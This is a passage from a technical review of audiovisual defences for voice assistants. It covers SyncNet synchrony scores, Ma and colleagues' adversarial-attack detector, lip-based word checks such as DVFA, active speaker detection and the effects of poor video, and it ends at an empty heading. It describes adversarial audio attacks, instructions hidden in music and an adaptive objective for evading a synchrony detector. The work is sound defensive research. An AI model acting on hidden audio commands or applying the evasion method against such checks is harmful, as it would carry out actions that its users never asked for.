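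To score a whole clip, SyncNet compares each five-frame window with the sound at every offset up to one second earlier or later. Moving the sound one frame at a time gives 51 offsets. It averages the distances over all the windows in the clip, which leaves one average distance D for each offset. The offset with the smallest D is the estimated delay between sound and picture, and the confidence score is

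confidence = median(D) − minimum(D)

The table works through four clips with invented distances, using five offsets instead of 51.

| Clip | −1 s | −0.5 s | 0 s | +0.5 s | +1 s | Median | Minimum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech, in step | 13.6 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Genuine speech, half a second out | 13.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
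| Genuine speech with added noise | 13.5 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| Silent face, voice from a television | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |

Confidence is high when one offset fits much better than the rest, and low when none stands out. A constant delay changes which offset fits best but not the confidence, so the score tolerates the natural gap between lips and sound, as well as a slow camera. Chung and Zisserman's example clips of matching speech score about 6 to 7.

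A single window is weak evidence, since the speaker may be pausing at that moment. For 81% of single windows and more than 99% of whole clips, SyncNet estimated the delay closely enough that a viewer would not notice the error. Chen et al. (2021), in *Audio-Visual Synchronisation in the Wild*, also found a later synchrony model far more reliable on 0.6-second clips than on 0.2-second ones.

Averaging also hides brief conflicts. Suppose an attack like PhantomSound, which adds a short sound to a live command, creates three frames of conflicting movement in a two-second clip. Seven of the clip's 46 windows include at least one of those frames. If the distance in all seven rose from 7 to 13, the clip's average would rise by only 0.9. These distances are invented too, but they show why SyncNet could easily miss a change to a single speech sound.

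### Ma and colleagues' experiment

Ma and colleagues used SyncNet's confidence score to detect adversarial attacks on audiovisual speech recognisers, and believed they were the first to try to detect such attacks. They expected adversarial noise to weaken the correlation between sound and video, which would lower the score, so their detector flags any clip that scores below a threshold.

The researchers attacked two speech recognisers. One was trained to identify single words using LRW, a collection of BBC clips that each last just over a second. The other was trained to transcribe whole sentences using GRID's six-word commands. The attacks were white-box and altered the audio and video together. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, the study's page of example clips, lists limits of 256, 512 and 1,024 on the change to each audio sample in the word attacks, and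 4, 8 and 16 on the change to each pixel. On the usual scales, the highest limits are about 3% of the largest possible sample value and 6% of a pixel's range.

Ma and colleagues attacked the word model with two methods. FGSM, which Tian and Xu later used against event recognisers, takes a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the best direction after each. With the tightest pixel limit, BIM took five steps of 64 on the sound, so no sample could change by more than 320. Because 320 is below both 512 and 1,024, the results for those two sound limits are identical.

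The attacks on the sentence model aimed at a chosen phrase. A fully targeted attack had to produce the whole phrase, while a partly targeted attack could get up to half the words wrong. For example, if the target were "bin blue at a zero please", "bin blue at c two now" would count as a successful partly targeted attack because three of its six words match.

| Attack | Effect on the recogniser | Detector's AUC |
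|---|---|---|
| Words, one step (FGSM) | Accuracy fell from 97.2% to between 10% and 38% | 0.83–0.99 |
| Words, several steps (BIM) | Accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.07% | 0.77–0.90 |
| Sentences, partly targeted | Output within 50% word error rate of the target | 0.74–0.84 |
| Sentences, fully targeted | Exact target in 2% of attempts at the tightest limits, and in 66% with four times the sound limit | 0.83–0.90 |

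The accuracy figures for BIM come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives 7%, which looks like a slip for 0.07%.

These AUCs are all well above chance, so the confidence score helps distinguish attacked clips from genuine ones. But an AUC of 0.77 means that in 23 of every 100 random pairs of one attacked and one genuine clip, the attacked clip appears better synchronised. The detector did worst on partly targeted sentences, and a partial success may be enough for an attacker if the changed words include the name of a device or a contact.

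On the word model, the multi-step attack, BIM, did more damage than the one-step attack, FGSM, and was also harder to detect. BIM fooled the recogniser almost every time. Louder noise in the FGSM attacks doesn't fully explain the difference in detection. When both methods had a sound limit of 256, their audio perturbations had the same peak, 31.30 dB below the speech, or about one thirty-seventh of its amplitude. The AUC at the three pixel limits was still lower for BIM (0.84, 0.81 and 0.77) than for FGSM (0.90, 0.86 and 0.83).

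A later study with the same aim adds no reliable evidence. It tested a deep convolutional network on attacks against models trained on LRW and GRID, and claimed 95.6% accuracy. According to Ramadan's *Retraction Note* (2022), the editor and publisher retracted the study after an investigation into a guest-edited issue found problems with a number of articles, including compromised peer review. The editor no longer has confidence in the results, though Ramadan disagrees with the retraction. The published figures are also inconsistent, since a precision of 88.1% and a recall of 89.3% give an F1 of 0.89, but the abstract reports 0.96.

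### Why the score falls

Ma and colleagues' explanation, a weaker correlation between sound and video, fits Case 2 badly. If a woman asks for a timer and a faint perturbation makes the recogniser output "open the garage door", the false words exist only in that output, which SyncNet never receives. The microphone still records her own sentence, in time with her lips, so a perfect measure of synchrony should pass the clip as genuine.

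SyncNet's score may fall because the noise disturbs SyncNet itself. In *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation*, Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022) found that this neural network is easy to disturb. They changed pixel values by at most 3, choosing the changes to worsen its score. The video looked the same, but the average distance rose by 1.5, roughly the difference between well and badly synchronised clips in their listening and viewing test. Ma and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes, of 4 to 16, but targeted the recogniser rather than SyncNet. Their changes would probably harm SyncNet's score less per pixel, but some harm is likely.

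Noise in the sound could have a similar effect. Nayak and colleagues calculated that SyncNet's score depends most heavily on silences, followed by sounds that involve the lips, such as "p" and "b". A perturbation changes silences proportionally far more than speech. If the background noise in a pause peaks at 20 on the 16-bit scale, a perturbation of 256 is about 13 times as large as that noise, but it adds less than 3% to a vowel that peaks at 9,400. SyncNet may be scoring the perturbed pause as if it were speech from a closed mouth. This is a conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested it on Ma and colleagues' clips.

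Other researchers have seen SyncNet's scores change for reasons unrelated to synchrony:

- *Seeing Voices* (2025) used SyncNet to select training videos for a video generator. Clips with background noise or singing typically had lower confidence, even when the estimated delay was small.
- *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) reports that changing only the audio encoding moved the scores by 0.4 on average and by as much as 1.2, with no difference that people could notice.
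- *KeyFace* (2025) found that moving the picture sideways by 75 pixels or rotating it by 20 degrees changed the scores substantially.

The observation in *Seeing Voices* is the closest of these to a test with ordinary noise, but it comes without figures.

The noise explanation also fits the surprising result for BIM. FGSM changes every audio sample by the full limit, while BIM can change many samples by less. If BIM's changes were spread evenly between the lower and upper limits, its noise would be about 5 dB quieter than FGSM's, despite having the same peak. A score that responds to the amount of noise would then fall less under BIM. If the score measured how well the recognised words matched the lips, BIM should have been easier to detect, because it left almost no words correct.

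This doesn't prove that the detector responds only to noise. A perturbation calculated for a particular phrase might contain faint traces of that phrase's sounds that conflict with the lip movements, so the detector could be responding to both the noise and the mismatch.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ma and colleagues report no control with random noise, which would be the most useful addition. This control would add random noise to the sound and video of genuine clips, with the same overall energy as the adversarial perturbation, and compare the scores. Matching only the peak would not be enough, because FGSM and BIM perturbations with the same peak can differ in energy. If random noise lowered the score just as much, the detector would be responding to noise in general, and a running tap or an extractor fan might set it off. If genuine clips kept their high scores despite the noise,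 SyncNet would be responding to something specific to attacks.

Every attack in the experiment also altered the video. In Case 2, the attacker has no access to the camera, so SyncNet would receive unaltered video. Testing an attack on the sound alone would show how much of the detector's success came from the altered pixels. Such an attack could be harder to detect because the video is no longer disturbed, or easier because the attacker might need a louder perturbation to overcome the evidence from the lips.

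Ma and colleagues also worked with digital files. Over the air, room echoes and household noise would alter both genuine commands and attacks, which could bring their scores closer together. But the attacker would usually have to make the perturbation louder, which might separate the scores again. A test with a loudspeaker, a microphone and a person speaking in front of a camera would show which effect is larger.

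None of the attackers in the study knew about the detector. An adaptive attacker would try to keep SyncNet's confidence C high while changing the recogniser's output, for example by searching for perturbations that

minimise J(f(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), z) − λ·C(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ)

Here a and v are the original sound and video, δₐ and δᵥ are the changes to each, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. J, f and z are the error measure, the recogniser and the target phrase, as before. An attacker who can't alter the video sets δᵥ to zero.

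Nayak and colleagues found it much harder to improve SyncNet's score than to worsen it, and larger one-step changes worsened it even when they were meant to help. This gives defenders only a little hope, because the clips were genuine and probably already had close to the best possible score. An adaptive attacker only has to undo the drop in score that the perturbation caused, and several small steps might work where one large step fails. Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021), in *DARE*, have already published an attack aimed at a detector of this kind.

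### When the voice comes from somewhere else

A synchrony check should do better in Case 1, where a command arrives while no visible person is speaking, because the whole voice lacks matching lip movement. In Case 2, only a faint added sound does. Ma and colleagues tested no Case 1 clips, so this is an inference, but research on dubbed television gives some idea of the scores.

Nayak and colleagues ran SyncNet on the series *Heroes*, in English and in a German dub. They separated lines spoken by a visible actor from lines spoken off screen. The table also includes the average confidence for the two collections that Ma and colleagues used.

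| Material | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GRID | 7.68 | – |
| LRW | 6.93 | – |
| *Heroes*, English, on screen | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| *Heroes*, German dub, on screen | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| *Heroes*, English, off screen | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The off-screen lines are the closest match to Case 1. Chung and Zisserman expected a very low score for a person who isn't speaking, but 1.5 is well above zero, partly because the smallest of many distances will be below the median by chance, even when sound and picture are unrelated.

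A score of 1.5 is easy to distinguish from the scores for GRID or LRW, but not from those for genuine speech in *Heroes*, where lighting and camera angles vary. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would reject about 95% of the off-screen lines but also about 38% of the lines spoken on screen. Video of someone speaking in a kitchen may be more like a television drama than a studio recording of someone facing the camera.

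The choice of score affects which attacks are easy to detect. Nayak and colleagues also recorded SyncNet's smallest average distance, which was 8.6 for English lines on screen, 9.7 for English lines off screen and 10.5 for the German dub on screen. By this measure, wrong lip movements were a worse match than no lips. Case 1 would therefore be harder to detect than a badly dubbed film with a detector that used this distance alone.

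The synchrony check may have more trouble when a silent person is in view than when the room is empty. Most of the off-screen clips had no moving lips in view, but an owner reading in front of a smart display gives the network a clear picture of a closed mouth. *Audio-driven Talking Face Generation with Stabilized Synchronization Loss* (2023) found that a network related to SyncNet sometimes gave high scores to silent lips paired with speech. An assistant could avoid this mistake by running the synchrony check only after detecting that the lips are moving. A newer network that Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Convolutional SyncNet* might also help. It outputs a probability, which makes a threshold easier to choose, and they used it to flag speech from people off screen.

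The lips may also be moving for another reason, such as when a man is chatting to a guest while a malicious charging cable sends his phone a complete spoken command. The microphone signal then contains a different sentence from the one his lips form in the video. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar mismatch in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* by replacing the speech in clips of TED and TEDx talks. In half of these clips, the new speech came from the same speaker, so a change of voice could not reveal the replacement.

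Their detector, C-MIND, works on two-second clips and compares sound and mouth at each moment. From the sound embedding a and the mouth embedding v, it builds the list

c = [a, v, a·v, |a − v|]

where the product a·v and the difference |a − v| are taken number by number. The product captures agreement and the difference captures conflict. A classifier then judges the whole sequence of these lists. C-MIND detected 96% of the clips with replaced speech and accepted 99% of the genuine ones. For speakers who did not appear in the training data, it detected 94% of replacements with another person's voice and 93% of those with the same person's.

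Comparing the streams moment by moment was essential. When Zong and colleagues summarised the sound and the mouth movements over the whole clip before comparing them, the model detected only about 6% of the replacements. Joining the two embeddings at each moment raised this to at least 92%, even without the product or the difference.

Zong and colleagues' own reproduction of SyncNet did far worse. It flagged 79% of the clips with replaced speech but also 74% of the genuine ones, hardly better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the published average confidence on LRS3, the source of the genuine clips, which is 7.59, about as high as on GRID. The reproduction or its threshold may be at fault, and the comparison probably makes SyncNet look worse than it is.

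C-MIND's results also can't be used to predict how well it would work in Case 2. Its training and test sets included the same kind of replaced speech, and Zong and colleagues did not test it with added noise or compressed audio. A faint perturbation leaves the speaker's own sentence in place, so the lips and the sound would match at nearly every moment C-MIND compares.

Checking synchrony is also unlikely to reveal the hidden instruction in Case 3, because music may lower the confidence score whether or not it contains an instruction. With a strict threshold, the assistant would then refuse the user's genuine request because the radio was on, and with a lenient one it would accept the hidden instruction along with the request.

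## Checking that the recognised words match the lips

A synchrony check compares the video with the sound, but in Case 2 the false words appear only in the recogniser's output, so a defence has to compare the video with that output. The defence could have two stages. First, active speaker detection would check whether anyone in view is talking, which should stop most attacks in Case 1, where no visible person is speaking. Then a word check would test whether the recognised words fit the lip movements. Researchers have built parts of both stages, mainly for subtitling and for exposing faked videos, but no published study seems to have tested a word check on adversarial audio.

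### Is anyone in view talking?

Moving lips are a weak sign of speech, because people also chew, yawn and smile. Active speaker detectors therefore use both sound and video to estimate whether a face is talking. A voice assistant could check this estimate for each video frame of a command, and refuse the command if the detector finds a talking face in too few frames.

Suppose a television plays a two-second shopping order while the owner eats breakfast in front of the camera. At 25 frames per second, the order spans 50 frames. If the assistant requires a talking face in at least 40 frames and the detector finds one in only 4 frames, the assistant rejects the order. The check has to cover the whole command, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the user to say "Hey Google" and add a command after it.

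Simpler defences don't need a camera. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, describes a system that accepts voice commands only after it detects motion. It can reject commands from people who are sitting still, and it would presumably accept a command from the television as the owner walked past. The survey also covers a trial of VAuth, the wearable vibration sensor, with 18 people and 30 commands. VAuth detected over 97% of genuine commands with almost no false positives, whether people wore it in glasses, earbuds or a necklace.

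Active speaker detectors' high scores come mostly from tests on films. The usual test collection, AVA-ActiveSpeaker, consists of 262 clips from Hollywood films, according to *Speaker Embedding Informed Audiovisual Active Speaker Detection for Egocentric Recordings* (2025). *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection* (2025) reports that the best models are nearly perfect on AVA but do significantly worse on a new collection with more languages, more background noise and more people in view. Conditions in a family kitchen are probably closer to those in the new collection.

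Even a perfect gate would let through an attack played while the user is talking. PhantomSound got past liveness detectors this way. One of those detectors, Void, accepted fewer than 15% of the attacks that Guo and colleagues played through a loudspeaker alone.

### Scoring the recognised words

The word check has to measure how well the recognised words w explain the video v, compared with the other things the user might have said. A natural score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

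score(w) = log p(v | w) − log p(v)

Here p(v | w) is the probability of these lip movements if the user said w. The second term averages over every command c that the user might have given, weighted by how often the user gives it:

p(v) = Σ p(c)·p(v | c)

A score of zero means that the recognised words fit the lips as well as the average command does. A strongly negative score suggests that the user said something else.

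The table shows the calculation for two recordings from a household that uses four commands equally often. The values for the fit of each command, p(v | c), are invented, and their scale is arbitrary because only their ratios matter. The scores use natural logarithms.

| Command | Fit when the user says "play some music" | Score | Fit when the user says "call Pat" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play some music | 397 | +1.38 | 1 | −4.61 |
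| unlock the door | 1 | −4.61 | 1 | −4.61 |
| call Pat | 1 | −4.61 | 203 | +0.71 |
| call Matt | 1 | −4.61 | 195 | +0.67 |
| Average, p(v) | 100 | | 100 | |

If a perturbation turns "play some music" into "unlock the door", the score is −4.61. The lip movements are 100 times less likely under the false command than under the average command, so the assistant should refuse. If a perturbation turns "call Pat" into "call Matt", the false command scores +0.67, almost the same as the true one. The two commands are homophenes, so the video is only 1.04 times as likely under the true command as under the false one, which is almost no evidence. The false command's score is positive because the lip movements rule out the commands about music and the door.

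A command that the user gives often cannot score very high, even when it is genuine. The average p(v) includes the term p(w)·p(v | w), so the score cannot exceed −log p(w), which is 1.39 for four equally common commands. If half of a family's commands were "stop", that command could score at most 0.69. Negative scores have no such limit, so the check is better at detecting false commands than at confirming genuine ones.

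The average also has to include speech that isn't a command. Suppose a man is telling a guest about his holiday while a malicious charging cable injects "call Pat". None of the four commands fits his lips well, but "call Pat" has a fit of 2 and the others each have a fit of 1, so the average is 1.25 and "call Pat" scores +0.47. If the average also includes ordinary conversation, with half the total probability and a fit of 200, the score drops to −3.9.

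A developer could estimate the score with an existing lip reader. By Bayes' rule, it is equal to

log p(w | v) − log p(w)

A lip reader estimates the first term, and a language model estimates the second. Prajwal and colleagues added a language model's score to their lip reader's score, and this favours common sentences. A security check would instead subtract the language model's score, so that a command gets no credit just for being common. The correction would be incomplete, because lip readers also learn about language during training.

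### Why checking a sentence is easier than reading lips

Checking the recognised words against the lips only requires deciding whether the mouth movements are inconsistent with one sentence, whereas lip reading without a transcript requires finding the right sentence among all possible ones. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences.

The likelihood ratio can also tolerate ambiguity that would count as an error in lip reading. If the user says "call Pat" and the lip reader outputs "call Matt", a defence that compares the two transcripts raises a false alarm. With the likelihood ratio, the recogniser's "call Pat" scores +0.71 and passes.

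To detect deepfakes, Bohacek and Farid (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, transcribed the sound with a speech recogniser and the video with a lip reader. The two transcripts differed much more for faked lip movements than for authentic videos. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *DiMoDif*, tested a similar method on three collections of faked videos. They counted the edits needed to turn one transcript into the other and divided by the combined length of the two. They also built a detector, DiMoDif, that compares the internal features of a lip reader and a speech recogniser frame by frame instead of comparing transcripts. The table gives the AUC of each method.

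| Collection | Altered part of each fake | Comparing transcripts | DiMoDif |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | Whole clip | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| LAV-DF | Short passages | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | Passages about half as long as in LAV-DF | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Comparing transcripts works well when the whole clip is fake, but less well when the altered passage is shorter. A lip reader makes so many mistakes on genuine speech that one or two false words are hard to tell from its usual errors. This matters for voice assistants because an attacker may need to change only one word, such as "off" to "on".

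DiMoDif's scores don't predict how well it would detect adversarial audio. It was trained on fakes from the same collections used to test it, and many of those fakes have altered faces, which can cause lip-reading errors. When Koutlis and Papadopoulos tested it on real video with a synthetic voice, without training it on that kind of fake, its AUC was 0.52, against 0.66 for comparing transcripts. If the synthetic voice repeats the original words, there is no false word for either method to detect.

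Koutlis and Papadopoulos keep the lip reader separate from the audio because combining the two can hide the mismatches a detector needs to find. A word check on a voice assistant should also process the video without access to the audio, and receive only the assistant's transcript of it.

Some deepfake checks start from known words. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* tests whether the mouth has the right shape for the closed-lip sounds "m", "b" and "p". This would help tell "play some music" from "unlock the door", but it would not help with commands that contain none of these sounds. *Watch Those Words* (2023) trains a separate classifier for each word to check whether the speaker's facial movements match it. Zong and colleagues describe these movements as specific to a person, so an assistant might need recordings of everyone in the household.

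A small set of commands makes the task easier still. *Lip-Siri* (2026) describes a system that reads silent speech from reflected Wi-Fi signals instead of video. When restricted to 100 words common in voice commands, the system averaged 92% accuracy with two volunteers, higher than in its general test. This is weak evidence about lip video because the test used only two volunteers and no camera, but Xue and colleagues' 0.99% word error rate on the 51 words of GRID also suggests that a small vocabulary helps.

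If the list of commands is short, the assistant can also calculate p(v) by scoring every command. The manufacturer could search the list for homophenes in advance and have the assistant ask for confirmation whenever one comes up. These advantages are smaller for contact names, song titles and dictated messages, and an assistant built on an audio-language model may accept any request.

### Deep Visual Forced Alignment

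*Deep Visual Forced Alignment* (Kim, Kim and Ro, 2023) comes closest to a working word check. Forced alignment means working out when a speaker says each word of a known transcript, for example to time subtitles. It normally uses the sound, but the paper's system, DVFA, uses silent video of the face. DVFA also finds words in the transcript that don't match the lips.

DVFA encodes the video frames and the words separately, then passes both to a network that can relate any frame to any word. Two predictors use the result:

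- The Text Alignment Predictor labels every video frame with the position of the word being spoken, or as silence, or as speech that is missing from the transcript. If three words last one, three and two frames, the correct labels are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3.
- The Text Presence Predictor gives every word in the transcript a probability that the person in the video says it.

If the transcript adds a word the speaker never said, the presence predictor should give that word a low probability. If the transcript leaves out a word the speaker did say, the alignment predictor should label that word's frames as missing speech. A substituted word causes both errors at once. In one example, a lip reader transcribed "it might be viable" as "it might be vitamin". The presence predictor rejected "vitamin" and the alignment predictor marked the same moment as missing speech, although both words begin with the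 same visible "v".

During training, Kim and colleagues added each kind of error to the transcripts 10% of the time. They tested the system on LRS2 and LRS3. In the tests of added and deleted words, half the transcripts contained an error, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | LRS2 | LRS3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in detecting added words | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy in detecting deleted words | 89.0% | 83.9% |
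| Frames matched to the right word | 84.2% | 80.2% |
| Frames matched to the right word, best earlier method | 75.0% | 61.8% |
| Frames matched to the right speech sound | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Average error in the start and end of a word | 68 ms | 98 ms |

These results are much better than open lip reading on the same collections would suggest. When Kim and colleagues wrote, the best lip readers still got more than a quarter of the words wrong. But DVFA might not catch 98% of attacks, because Kim and colleagues drew the added words at random from the training vocabulary, and a random word usually looks quite different from anything the speaker said. They also did not separately score substituted words, which are the typical result of a Case 2 attack.

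DVFA would probably do worst against attacks like PhantomSound, where the false word may share most of its lip movements with the true one. DVFA's accuracy drops to about 60% when it has to locate single speech sounds. Kim and colleagues point out that some of these sounds last under 30 milliseconds, while a video frame at 25 frames per second covers 40 milliseconds.

DVFA has a clear advantage over a synchrony network such as SyncNet in detecting adversarial audio because it receives no sound. A perturbation or the noise of a running tap can therefore affect it only by changing the transcript.

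The alignment predictor could also detect an attack that deletes a command, such as Carlini and Wagner's attack that produces an empty transcript, because it should label the lip movements as speech missing from the transcript.

Ma and colleagues proposed looking for better measures of the correlation between sound and video, rather than checking words. A first test of the word check would take fairly little work, because an attack on the sound alone leaves the video unchanged. Researchers could pair videos of real commands with the false transcripts that published attacks have produced, and run DVFA on the pairs. The false transcripts should include near-homophenes, because an attacker who knew about the check would choose a target phrase that could plausibly match the user's lip movements.

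### Asking the user to say a phrase

Some login systems already display random digits and record video of the user's mouth as they read the digits aloud. Randomising the digits prevents an attacker from replaying an old video, and the system knows the exact sequence to compare with the lip movements.

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied six cloud companies, four of which offered a spoken-digit check. Only one of the four compared the speaker's lip movements with the digits. The researchers tested each service with videos in which the lips matched the audio, didn't match it, or never moved. One company claimed to check the lips, but its service accepted videos with no lip movement. Another required the lips to move but not to match the digits.

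That comparison made a large difference. The same company's check on silent video, which set no phrase, accepted more than 90% of the fakes made with the best methods. The spoken-digit check accepted none of the fakes whose lip movements didn't match the digits. This is the most direct evidence that a commercial service can reject a voice because the lips form other words. However, the audio in those fakes contained the required digits, whereas a perturbation makes the recogniser output words that nobody can hear. The service also remained at high risk from fakes with matching lips, a form of Case 4.

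Making the code longer did not improve security, and Li and colleagues recommend using more than digits. For a check on lip movements, the best phrases would have few homophenes (words that look alike on the lips).

Newer designs use lip reading for the comparison. *A deep learning approach for strengthening person identification in face-based authentication systems* (2025) combines face recognition with a lip reader that transcribes silently mouthed words, and reports a word error rate of 0.79%. A rate this low probably depends on a restricted vocabulary, like GRID's. FaceLip, by Zhou and colleagues, also requires a passcode, but its sonar does not identify the words.

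An assistant could ask the user to say a phrase before it carries out a risky action. If it only displayed "please say: purple window", a user who had asked for a timer might comply and unknowingly authorise an attacker's command to open the garage door. So the prompt has to name the action, as in "to open the garage door, say: purple window". Much of the protection would then come from the user, who would notice the wrong action and stay silent. The lip check would make it harder for the attacker to answer the prompt through a loudspeaker. Each prompt adds several seconds, which people might accept when unlocking a door but not when turning on a lamp.

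### When there is no transcript

An attack can pass both stages in Case 3, where a hidden instruction accompanies the user's genuine speech. Suppose a man asks about tomorrow's weather while music is playing. The gate finds a talking face, and a separate recogniser's transcript of his question matches his lips. An instruction hidden in the music, as in AudioHijack, may never appear in a transcript.

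A detector that needs no transcript doesn't solve this problem, because in Case 3 the man's own voice still matches his mouth. One such detector, Zong and colleagues' C-MIND, did better than ten human judges, who caught 87% to 88% of clips with replaced speech.

The remaining option is to check the action instead of the words. No published study seems to have tested this for voice assistants, so what follows is inference. Before the assistant forwards messages or opens a door, the check would ask whether that action follows from something the user visibly said. The likelihood ratio extends to an action A if p(v | w) becomes an average over the sentences a person might use to request it:

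score(A) = log Σ p(w | A)·p(v | w) − log p(v)

The man's lip movements match none of the usual ways of asking an assistant to forward messages, so forwarding should get a strongly negative score. Looking up the weather should get a positive one. The assistant could then answer his question and refuse the rest. The calculation needs no transcript, but it needs a good list of possible requests, and people can ask for the same thing in many ways.

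If a separate recogniser is available, the assistant could use its transcript to narrow the search. The assistant would keep only the words that match the speaker's lip movements and pass them, along with the proposed action, to a second language model, which would judge whether the words justify the action. The second model should not receive the original audio, because the hidden instruction might influence it too. If the recogniser also transcribed the hidden instruction, a system like DVFA should mark those words as added and remove them.

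It will often be hard to judge whether an action follows from what the user visibly said. "Sort out my evening" could justify reading a calendar and messaging a friend, although the user mentioned neither. "Yes, do that" makes sense only with the conversation before it, so the assistant would have to keep a record of which earlier requests the user had visibly made. A lenient rule would be easier for an attacker to exploit, but a strict one would block much of what makes these assistants useful. If the user asks the assistant to email a summary of a meeting, an instruction hidden in the recording could change the recipient or the contents, and the action would still seem to follow from the request. The check would have to cover those details as well as the type of action, and the user may never have said them aloud.

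## Poor video, missing faces and false alarms

Every visual check needs a clear view of the user's mouth, which a household camera often can't provide. Poor video can cause false alarms if the check treats a bad picture as a mismatch, and missed attacks if the assistant ignores the camera when the picture is bad. Researchers have studied poor video mainly to improve speech recognition and active speaker detection. These studies didn't measure attack detection, so the consequences for a visual check are inferences.

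### Distance and frame rate

MISP2021, a collection of Mandarin conversations in home entertainment settings, is one of the closer matches to a smart display across a living room. In *M2S-AVSR*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their recogniser on the collection's far-field sound and video. The character error rate, which counts characters instead of words, was 76.4% from the lips alone, 25.1% from the sound alone and 22.0% from both. Video helped a little with transcription, but a word check would have to rely on the lips alone. Some speakers in these recordings also cover their mouths, so distance isn't the only cause of the lip-reading errors.

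A distant face fills fewer pixels. Something of width or height w fills about

pixels = w·N / (2d·tan(θ/2))

where d is its distance from the camera, N the width of the picture in pixels and θ the camera's horizontal field of view. Active speaker detectors do significantly worse when a face is less than 64 pixels wide, according to *FabuLight-ASD* (2024). For a picture 1,280 pixels wide, an 80-degree lens and a face 15 cm wide, that limit comes at about 1.8 metres.

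Lip reading may work from a little further away. In *Resolution limits on visual speech recognition* (2017), Bear, Harvey and colleagues compared 18 resolutions of video of two people reciting Poe's "The Raven". Recognition became unreliable when the closed lips were less than four pixels high. With the same camera, lips 18 mm high would be four pixels high at about 3.4 metres. But Bear and colleagues used an older type of recogniser and located the lips in the full-resolution video, so they didn't test how hard it is to find a tiny mouth.

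Face detection may be the first stage to fail. *AVA-ActiveSpeaker* (2019), which introduced the standard collection of film clips, includes examples where the software missed small or backlit faces. If that happens when someone gives a command from the sofa, the assistant can't tell that command from one played in an empty room.

Even when the software finds the face, it may misjudge whether that person is talking. In *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection*, the best model had a mean average precision of 83.2 on the harder collection of online videos, compared with over 95 on the film clips. It scored 77.9 on scenes that combined at least two difficulties, such as background noise and a crowd. The researchers excluded videos with very low resolution, heavily covered faces or overpowering music, so the model could do worse in some living rooms. Average precision measures ranking, so these scores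 don't translate directly into a false-alarm rate.

A low frame rate mainly harms the word check. Even at 25 to 30 frames per second, the lips can close and reopen between frames, as *Event-Based Dynamic Lip Region Estimation During Speech* (2026) points out. If the camera misses the closure in "Pat", the video no longer rules out "cat". The check may also be less accurate when the video's frame rate differs from that of the training data. *Decoding visemes* (2017) describes earlier research in which lip reading worked best when the two rates matched.

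### Blur, darkness and head angle

In *GLip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the LRS3 test clips by picture quality and head angle. The table gives lip-reading word error rates for a version of Auto-AVSR trained on 438 hours of speech. The version that reached 19.1% on LRS3 was trained on far more data.

| Condition | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Blur | 30.2% clear, 35.0% medium, 47.3% blurry |
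| Lighting | 37.1% bright, 34.3% moderate, 37.5% dark |
| Head angle | 33.2% up to 30°, 39.3% from 30° to 60°, 37.6% above 60° |
| Mouth | 34.0% uncovered, 41.0% partly covered |

Blur did the most harm. Lighting made little difference, but the test videos were TED talks, and a dark TED stage is probably much brighter than a bedroom at night. In a dim room, a camera may also need a longer exposure, which blurs moving lips. That would affect the word check first, because it relies on fine detail, while a synchrony check might still detect the mouth opening and closing.

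Wang and colleagues' lip reader, GLip, combines information from several parts of the face. It reduced the error rate for partly covered mouths from 41.0% to 35.1%. But on clips from 20 Chinese films, its lowest character error rate was still 84.7%.

Su and colleagues tested the effect of head angle by generating views of LRS3 speakers from 5 and 15 degrees to the side. They also masked the lips at ratios of 0.1 and 0.3. The table gives word error rates, and every test in it included a babble of other voices as loud as the speech.

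| Recogniser | Original video | 5° shift | 15° shift | Masking 0.1 | Masking 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | 5.80% | 9.60% | 14.08% | 7.29% | 11.14% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 5.52% | 6.36% | 7.25% | 6.16% | 8.42% |
| M2S-AVSR | 2.02% | 3.86% | 4.05% | 4.60% | 5.77% |

M2S-AVSR had the lowest error rates throughout, but even a 5-degree shift nearly doubled its errors. An audio-only version of Whisper had an error rate of 11.1% in the same noise. AV-HuBERT therefore did worse with video from 15 degrees than Whisper did with no video, although the two models differ in other ways. The masking results are harder to interpret because the paper describes masking in one place as hiding part of the lips and in another as removing frames.

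Some of the harm from the 5-degree shift may come from flaws in the generated faces. Real side views seem to cause less trouble. In the *GLip* test, Auto-AVSR did slightly better above 60 degrees than between 30 and 60. On OuluVS2, a collection filmed from five angles, Su and colleagues found that several models did best at around 45 degrees. A visual check may tolerate a turned head if its training includes real side views.

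In the dark, a device can film a speaker's mouth using near-infrared light, which people can't see. Daou, Rekik and colleagues (2023), in *Near-infrared Lipreading System for Driver-Car Interaction*, recorded 29 people saying 12 car commands to a near-infrared camera. Their lip reader identified 98.5% of commands from familiar speakers and 92.2% from new ones. It most often confused "mute", "cooler" and "warmer". If a system that checks the audio against lip-read words had the same weakness, it could miss an attack that changes "cooler" to "warmer".

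### Covered mouths

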